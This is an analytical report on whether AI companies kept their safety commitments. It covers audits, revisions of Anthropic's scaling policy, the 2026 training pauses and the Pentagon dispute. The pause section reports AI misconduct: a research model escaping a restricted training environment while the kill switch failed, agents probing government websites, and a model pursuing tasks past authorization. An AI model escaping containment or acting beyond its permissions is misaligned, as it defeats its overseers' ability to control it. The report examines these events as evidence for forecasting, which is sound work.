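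The panel's views could also affect the ranking. One of the Future of Life Institute's criticisms of Mistral is that its leaders play down extreme risks, which suggests that a company could gain marks by talking about those risks more seriously. If auditors give marks for language, a link between safety talk and audit scores is weaker evidence that the talk predicts conduct. The effect on the ranking looks small, though, because in the five areas other than existential safety, the institute still gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the three highest grades, and Mistral is last or tied for last in all five.

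Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the approach penalizes open-source work such as its own. Mistral publishes its model weights, so businesses that use its models can adjust them and add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some practices, since a developer can't monitor how people use a model that runs on the users' own computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral lacked the full safety framework it had promised at Seoul. Alibaba, which also publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

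### Where the audits agree

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in both the White House study and the 2026 index, and Anthropic also ranked first in the audits by The Midas Project and SaferAI. All of the scorers relied heavily on public documents, which makes their agreement less meaningful. These audits will all give a company a high score if it publishes a lot about safety and a low score if it does careful work without publishing it.

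Even so, a company's score in one audit gave some indication of what it would do next. Ten companies signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. An audit using evidence from before 2025 scored six of them above 60% on the White House commitments, and all six had published a framework by the end of 2025. Of the four that scored lower, Cohere and Nvidia had published one and IBM and Inflection had not. Ten companies are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the six had written their frameworks before Seoul. But all ten had promised to publish a framework, so a forecaster could not have used the promise alone to predict which of them would do it.

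Companies were no more likely to earn a point for a precisely worded pledge in the White House study. Twelve of the 16 companies got credit for advancing AI safety research, a pledge that almost any published research could satisfy. Only two got credit for red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House's list. A precise pledge tends to score lower because there are more ways to fall short, but its score is more informative about the company. This advantage is clearest with the Seoul deadline, because anyone could check whether a company had published a document.

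Public criticism seems to have had little effect on the companies that missed that deadline. Ten months after The Midas Project gave out its six Fs, METR's count had not changed. Laws may have more effect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will have a similar requirement from January 2027. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. All five already had frameworks, so the number of companies publishing them did not increase.

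California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The threat of a fine makes these commitments more credible than voluntary ones, but it also gives companies a reason to word them loosely. Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what would count as a violation.

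## How promises to pause changed as models neared the danger thresholds

Comparing successive versions of a safety framework shows how a company changed its promises as the time to keep them approached, which an audit at a single moment cannot show. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allows the longest comparison, because the company published the first version in September 2023 and keeps the later ones online, several with the changes marked.

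### How Anthropic's promise worked

The original policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model passed a danger threshold, such as being able to help produce biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft in place, or pause. Each set of protections belonged to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more. The promise was therefore vague about the later levels, where the protections would be harder to put in place and a pause was more likely.

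Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a narrow exception that allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, who trace this change, conclude that all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle. The new wording weakened the promise considerably, because a careless rival is much more likely than a worldwide emergency.

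Anthropic also used version 2.0 to report where it had fallen short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that none of this created more than minimal risk, which is plausible. It mostly responded by changing its rules rather than its practice, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and promising itself more flexibility.

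| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Safeguards may drop if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI that does AI research, instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower definition of the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
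| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; regular risk reports and public goals instead |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The trust that helps govern the company may request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 followed on July 8, 2026. The first version had lasted 13 months, but version 3.0 was revised four times in less than five months. Most of the revisions were small, but a forecaster who relies on a clause in a safety framework has to check that the current version still includes it.

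### One threshold kept, another replaced

Anthropic kept its promise in the first real test, in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. They include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company says it developed the classifiers to comply with its own policy, which, if true, means the promise affected its behavior.

Anthropic kept the security half of the promise less fully. Under the March version of its policy, ASL-3 security had to stop all company insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Under version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, it no longer had to stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. thezvi complains more generally that the company changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". Anthropic fully met the May requirement but only partly met the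 March one.

The next threshold concerned AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised for models clearly stronger than the previous one.

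Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the duty attached to it. To meet the new, higher threshold, AI must double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Williams and Freund explain that, for models that reach it, the company commits only to pursue the relevant goals on its own list. The company now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" about safety, but no longer requires itself to make one.

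The burden of the required safeguards explains Anthropic's record better than how close its models were to the thresholds. Anthropic did weaken the commitment just as the condition came close, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. But it had already widened the escape clause in October 2024, seven months before any model needed ASL-3, and it still put the ASL-3 safeguards in place when the condition arrived. By Anthropic's account, those safeguards were manageable, but the ones required at higher levels might not be.

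### Anthropic's reasons

The company said its main reasons for the rewrite were that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had done little, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone.

Biology is an example of the first problem. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end.

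To support its third reason, Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research institute. RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

These reasons do not all support the same change. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build the safeguards, so being unable to build them cannot by itself explain why it had to drop the promise. The argument about rivals can. Anthropic expects that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. That may be right, but it already had competitors in 2023. The change was in Anthropic's view of how likely they and the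 government were to cooperate. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said: "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point."

### For and against the change

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, initially disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused when the time came, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They prefer the third option, and point out that Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

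Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk will attract as much attention. They add that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the added openness, and that Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out.

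Other readers had believed Anthropic's promise to pause. thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling a critic of the original policy that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, one of the company's critics, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise. thezvi largely agrees and adds that withdrawing the promise in advance was better than breaking it silently.

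The dispute is partly about the word "commitment". The policy always said that Anthropic could revise it, so the company did not break its literal terms. But people decided whether to support Anthropic, or to work there, based on what its staff told them. The literal text turned out to be a better guide for forecasters than the staff's statements. Habryka had opened a prediction market on whether the company's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero. Hermle and Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies. They were right about the promise to pause, the policy's most demanding clause, though Anthropic kept the policy itself and the protections it had already built.

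### Whether the replacements arrived on time

Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with two new ones, and outsiders can check the dates of both. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, every three to six months. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not promise to reach.

Anthropic published the first Risk Report with the new policy on February 24. The second was out by August 14, when SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), at least ten days before the six-month deadline. As the headline indicates, the report covered an unreleased model, which version 3.0 requires when such a model poses significantly more risk than the public ones.

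The second report also disclosed a gap in how Anthropic had kept its older ASL-3 promise. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon classifiers were off. Someone checking the promise in the spring of 2026 would have found no sign of this, which shows how much an outside check can miss. The disclosure also counts in favor of the new reports, since a company that wanted only to look good would have left it out. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report.

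Anthropic has announced the completion of at least three Roadmap goals.

| Goal | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch unusually ambitious security research projects | Spring 2026 | Done by April 2; the company chose two projects and began work |
| Write an internal report on how data retention affects safeguards | Spring 2026 | Done March 29 |
| Find ways past its own weapons classifiers at least as well as outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Done October 6, 2026 |

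"Spring 2026" in the first two rows is when Anthropic reported the work finished, not a target date, so only the third goal can be checked against a deadline. The third goal was also the hardest. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic recalls having only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of the reward programs it had run for outside testers between April and September. For the other two goals, it only had to start something and write something. Anthropic graded all three itself. Its newest goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, is due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

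*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic says it has met the replacement threshold, which covers AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models, not on current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

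Anthropic had argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed. Consistent with that argument, it made the declaration once doing so had much less serious consequences for the company. But the declaration appeared in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, and the risk of a lawsuit may have influenced Anthropic more than the change in policy did.

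### Similar changes at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's and later added escape clauses of their own. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version made its adoption of the measures depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta had already limited its security promise to what was commercially practicable, and according to the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, it has also weakened its promise to pause.

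Under clauses like these, one company's decision to go ahead can release the others from their promises. The event most likely to cancel one promise would probably cancel the rest, so a forecaster should not treat four such promises as four independent chances of a pause.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic said at the time that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause.

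### The pauses that happened

By then companies had begun to pause, though not in the way their frameworks had described.

| Company and date (2026) | What it stopped | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures during internal use |
| OpenAI, disclosed in August | Two weeks of training on its latest models | A security incident and a possible threshold crossing |
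| OpenAI, announced September 25, ended October 1 | Training of its most capable models | An incident |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgment after testing |
| Anthropic, November to January | The main training run of its next model | Discretion |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Discretion |

The first pause was small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited use by staff failed in ways the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

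The August pause comes closest to a lab following a written rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After deciding on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required stricter monitoring of the model, so the threshold did affect its conduct. But OpenAI described the pause as a choice to take the time it needed, not as a requirement of the framework, and said it needed a broader approach than the framework offered.

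OpenAI also announced a new conditional rule for pausing. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same procedure. This rule is easier to apply than a capability threshold because it depends on an alert and a time limit rather than a disputed estimate of what a model could do. Outsiders can't see the alerts, so they can't tell how often staff follow the rule.

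The next pause came a month later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites over the summer. But the company's incident report linked the pause to a different event, on September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In that respect OpenAI was limited by capacity, since it wanted to be able to stop the model but its means of doing so did not work. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition only it could judge, and it resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier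 training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The company did not cite a published score that the model had failed to meet. On the same day, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, but it was still working on the rules. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision delayed OpenAI by only weeks.

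Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says that no incident or credible concern about one led to the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

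Anthropic did not release a new version of its policy with these steps. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed July's version 3.4 as the latest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". The essay calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment is also conditional, and it has no test, threshold or deadline.

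Anthropic delayed training nine months after dropping its promise to do so, and three months after saying that its guardrails made an OpenAI-style pause unnecessary. Neither statement would have helped anyone predict the delay. thezvi had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. It is debatable whether six weeks qualifies. Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

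Its effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, which is small largely because other research continues during the delay. Lifland expects more from a second measure, Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If that lasted throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from one group's model, and that group favors a much longer slowdown. But the gap between six weeks and three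 days is large enough that a pause can be expensive for a company and still give forecasters almost no reason to change their dates.

Of the six decisions in the table, three came after something went wrong and three were based on the company's judgment. None followed automatically from a capability threshold written in advance. Recent incidents therefore deserve more weight than the wording of a framework when estimating the chance of another pause. However, the table leaves out similar incidents that led to no pause, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there were.

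### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Laws in California and Europe now limit how freely companies can depart from or change their frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It does not specify when a developer must pause, and a company can still weaken its promises if it does so publicly.

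A lab can choose which of its promises to make legally binding. Anthropic meets its legal obligations with documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy may have changed its legal duties very little. OpenAI similarly has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models as the Californian and European laws define them. Its risk procedures apply to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Most of the pauses in 2026 concerned training or internal use, which such a document covers only in part.

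The European Union's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable models, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and go ahead only if a model stays within it. This is closer to a legal duty to pause than anything in SB 53. But each company proposes its own limit, so how strict the duty is depends on what regulators will accept.

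In an early complaint under California's SB 53, The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

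## Company positions on military use, openness, ownership and regulation

AI companies have also taken public positions on how much computing power safety research should get, whether militaries may use their models, who controls the company, and which laws they favor. No audit covers these positions, so the best way to check them is to trace individual cases from the original statement to the outcome.

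### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%.

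OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups, and it published no figures at the time that would show whether it had kept its promise. On the available evidence, the company dropped the promise within a year of making it.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because "secured to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 computing capacity. If capacity tripled every year, that amount would be about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. The promise therefore required the largest share of OpenAI's capacity at the start, which is when OpenAI seems to have stopped keeping it.

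### Control of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit controlled the company and investors' profits were capped. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed giving the company a more ordinary structure, in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. It said that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that people investing such large amounts wanted conventional shares.

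OpenAI backed down in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors.

OpenAI kept nonprofit control but dropped the limit on profits, so the outcome is "done in part". Institutional friction usually stops organizations from doing what they announced, but here it helped hold OpenAI to its original position. The two attorneys general had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets, whereas nobody had similar authority over the superalignment team's chips.

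### Military limits at Google and OpenAI

Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. The list included weapons whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google removed the list in February 2025, citing global competition and its belief that democracies should lead in AI.

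OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words and kept a narrower ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fit its mission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones.

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Google had dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue five months earlier, and OpenAI had narrowed its ban on military use 18 months earlier. Neither company had promised to do military work, but anyone who compared versions of their policies would have had good reason to expect it.

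Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies used to be reluctant to work with the military, but "Boy oh boy has that changed." He included Anthropic among the companies that now do.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contract bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to describe what followed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to agree. Amodei refused on February 26.

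In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He said today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore later drop the weapons ban, but not the surveillance ban, without contradicting itself.

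The Pentagon had publicly denied that it intended to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might be about how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Officials also objected to depending on a supplier that could change how its product behaves. A Pentagon memorandum cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave the court press reports saying that it had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

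The Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to lift the bans. It began carrying out the first two threats on the day its deadline expired. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and told defense contractors not to work with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). By March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A few officials could order all of this without anyone else's agreement, and the chain-of-approvals theory predicts that governments act quickly in such cases.

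Hegseth's announcement was broader than the formal action that followed. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, pointed out that the letter Anthropic received covered only contractors' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, not everything they did with it. He also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it changed providers. But he did not give up the two bans, and Anthropic had already said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on them.

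### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work might be at risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* also quotes his estimate that the total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars" if other customers were scared off. The company's lawyer said more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts and one financial firm had paused talks on a $50 million contract, ArcaMax reported.

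Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a judge for protection, so it had a reason to stress the harm. Growth elsewhere soon exceeded the feared losses. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reports that annualized revenue went on to pass $30 billion. At that rate, $500 million of lost Pentagon work would be less than 2% of revenue. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have grown even faster without the dispute, or whether the refusal won it customers and recruits.

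The dispute remains a risk for Anthropic. In its October filing for a stock market listing, the company warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The government can also apply pressure in other ways. In June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Claude models and lifted them 18 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, though it may have imposed them for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

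### Two court rulings

The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split on the designations. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the one made under the narrower law. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but forbids the wider campaign against the company (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Lin found that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

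In the latest ruling, however, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation on September 25 under a broader law from 2018 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under that law. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

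Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, such restrictions will become riskier for every AI company that sells to the military, and forecasters should expect fewer of them.

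The ruling may not stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

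Anthropic kept its position through a deadline, a presidential order and the loss of a major customer, which makes this the clearest case of a position that held when tested. It is much weaker evidence that the company will keep its other promises. On February 24, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic published the policy that dropped its promise to pause. Anyone who predicted both outcomes from a general belief about whether Anthropic keeps its word would have been wrong about one of them.

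OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. It described limits on the same two uses but accepted contract language that allowed "all lawful purposes". Two companies with similar stated limits thus responded differently when the Pentagon insisted on that language.

### Meta and open weights

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download. He argued that openness was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. But he had said in an interview that April that Meta would not release a model's weights if its capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

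Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but developers received them poorly. Meta never released the largest model it had announced with them. That summer it set up a new AI laboratory under Alexandr Wang, and Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The laboratory's first major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

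Meta broke no explicit promise, because Zuckerberg had never committed the company to opening every model. In his essay he argued for a strategy, which many readers treated as a commitment. Meta did change course, and the shift was visible in its language nine months before the closed release. AI Lab Watch recommends that labs explain their plans but distinguish them from binding commitments.

### Support for regulation

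A company can support regulation in general but oppose specific proposals. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk under the AI Act. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

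The lobbying in Europe was compatible with Altman's first testimony, because someone can want a licensing agency for future systems without wanting strict rules for current ones. His 2025 testimony is harder to reconcile with the first, since a license is a form of government approval. Altman changed course, although his original statement was advice to lawmakers rather than a promise.

Anthropic can look like an opponent or a supporter of AI regulation, depending on which date one checks. In July 2024 the company asked for major changes to SB 1047, including removing the state's power to enforce standards before any harm had happened. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower law now in force.

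### Promises kept with little notice

In September 2023 Anthropic wrote that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, would eventually choose a majority of its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which the trust elects that majority, so the company kept its promise. The trust's power is limited to the board, because the founders receive 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Nobody knows yet whether the trust would use its power against the founders' wishes.

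OpenAI kept a promise about openness while Meta was becoming less open. In March 2025 Altman said the company would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 "in the coming months". OpenAI released two open-weight models in August, after postponing the release twice.

Anthropic also announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, even outside China. By the company's own account, in Amodei's February statement, cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The decision also suited Anthropic's lobbying for strict controls on chip exports to China, so the lost revenue probably overstates how much it gave up.

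### ControlAI's collection of contradictions

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do in *Artificial Guarantees*, which it describes as a collection of inconsistent statements, "shifting baseline tactics" and broken promises. The list includes a promise only if someone has judged that the company failed to live up to it, so none of the three promises above would qualify. The list can help identify cases to investigate, but it can't be used to calculate how often companies keep their promises.

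Many of the entries aren't promises either. Of eight pairs about Anthropic and OpenAI, four compare a statement about danger or regulation with lobbying. Two more are about Altman now describing the risks more mildly, which is a change of opinion. The remaining two concern OpenAI's nonprofit status and Anthropic's supposed commitment not to advance the state of the art.

The entries on OpenAI and Anthropic both need more context than a pair of sentences can give. The OpenAI entry contrasts the company's nonprofit status with a report that Altman was considering a for-profit structure. It thus treats the case as settled long before the nonprofit kept control in 2025. The Anthropic entry contrasts a flat statement that the company "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities" with a model that it advertised as beating its competitors. Anthropic was less definite in its March 2023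 essay on its views, where it wrote that it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" and gave this as its reason for not publishing certain research. The later releases still fit badly with that wish, and some readers reasonably felt misled.

### Why some positions held

The cases above are also mostly famous disputes, not a representative sample, so the share of positions that companies kept is a poor guide to how often they keep them in general. The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions under which companies kept or dropped a position.

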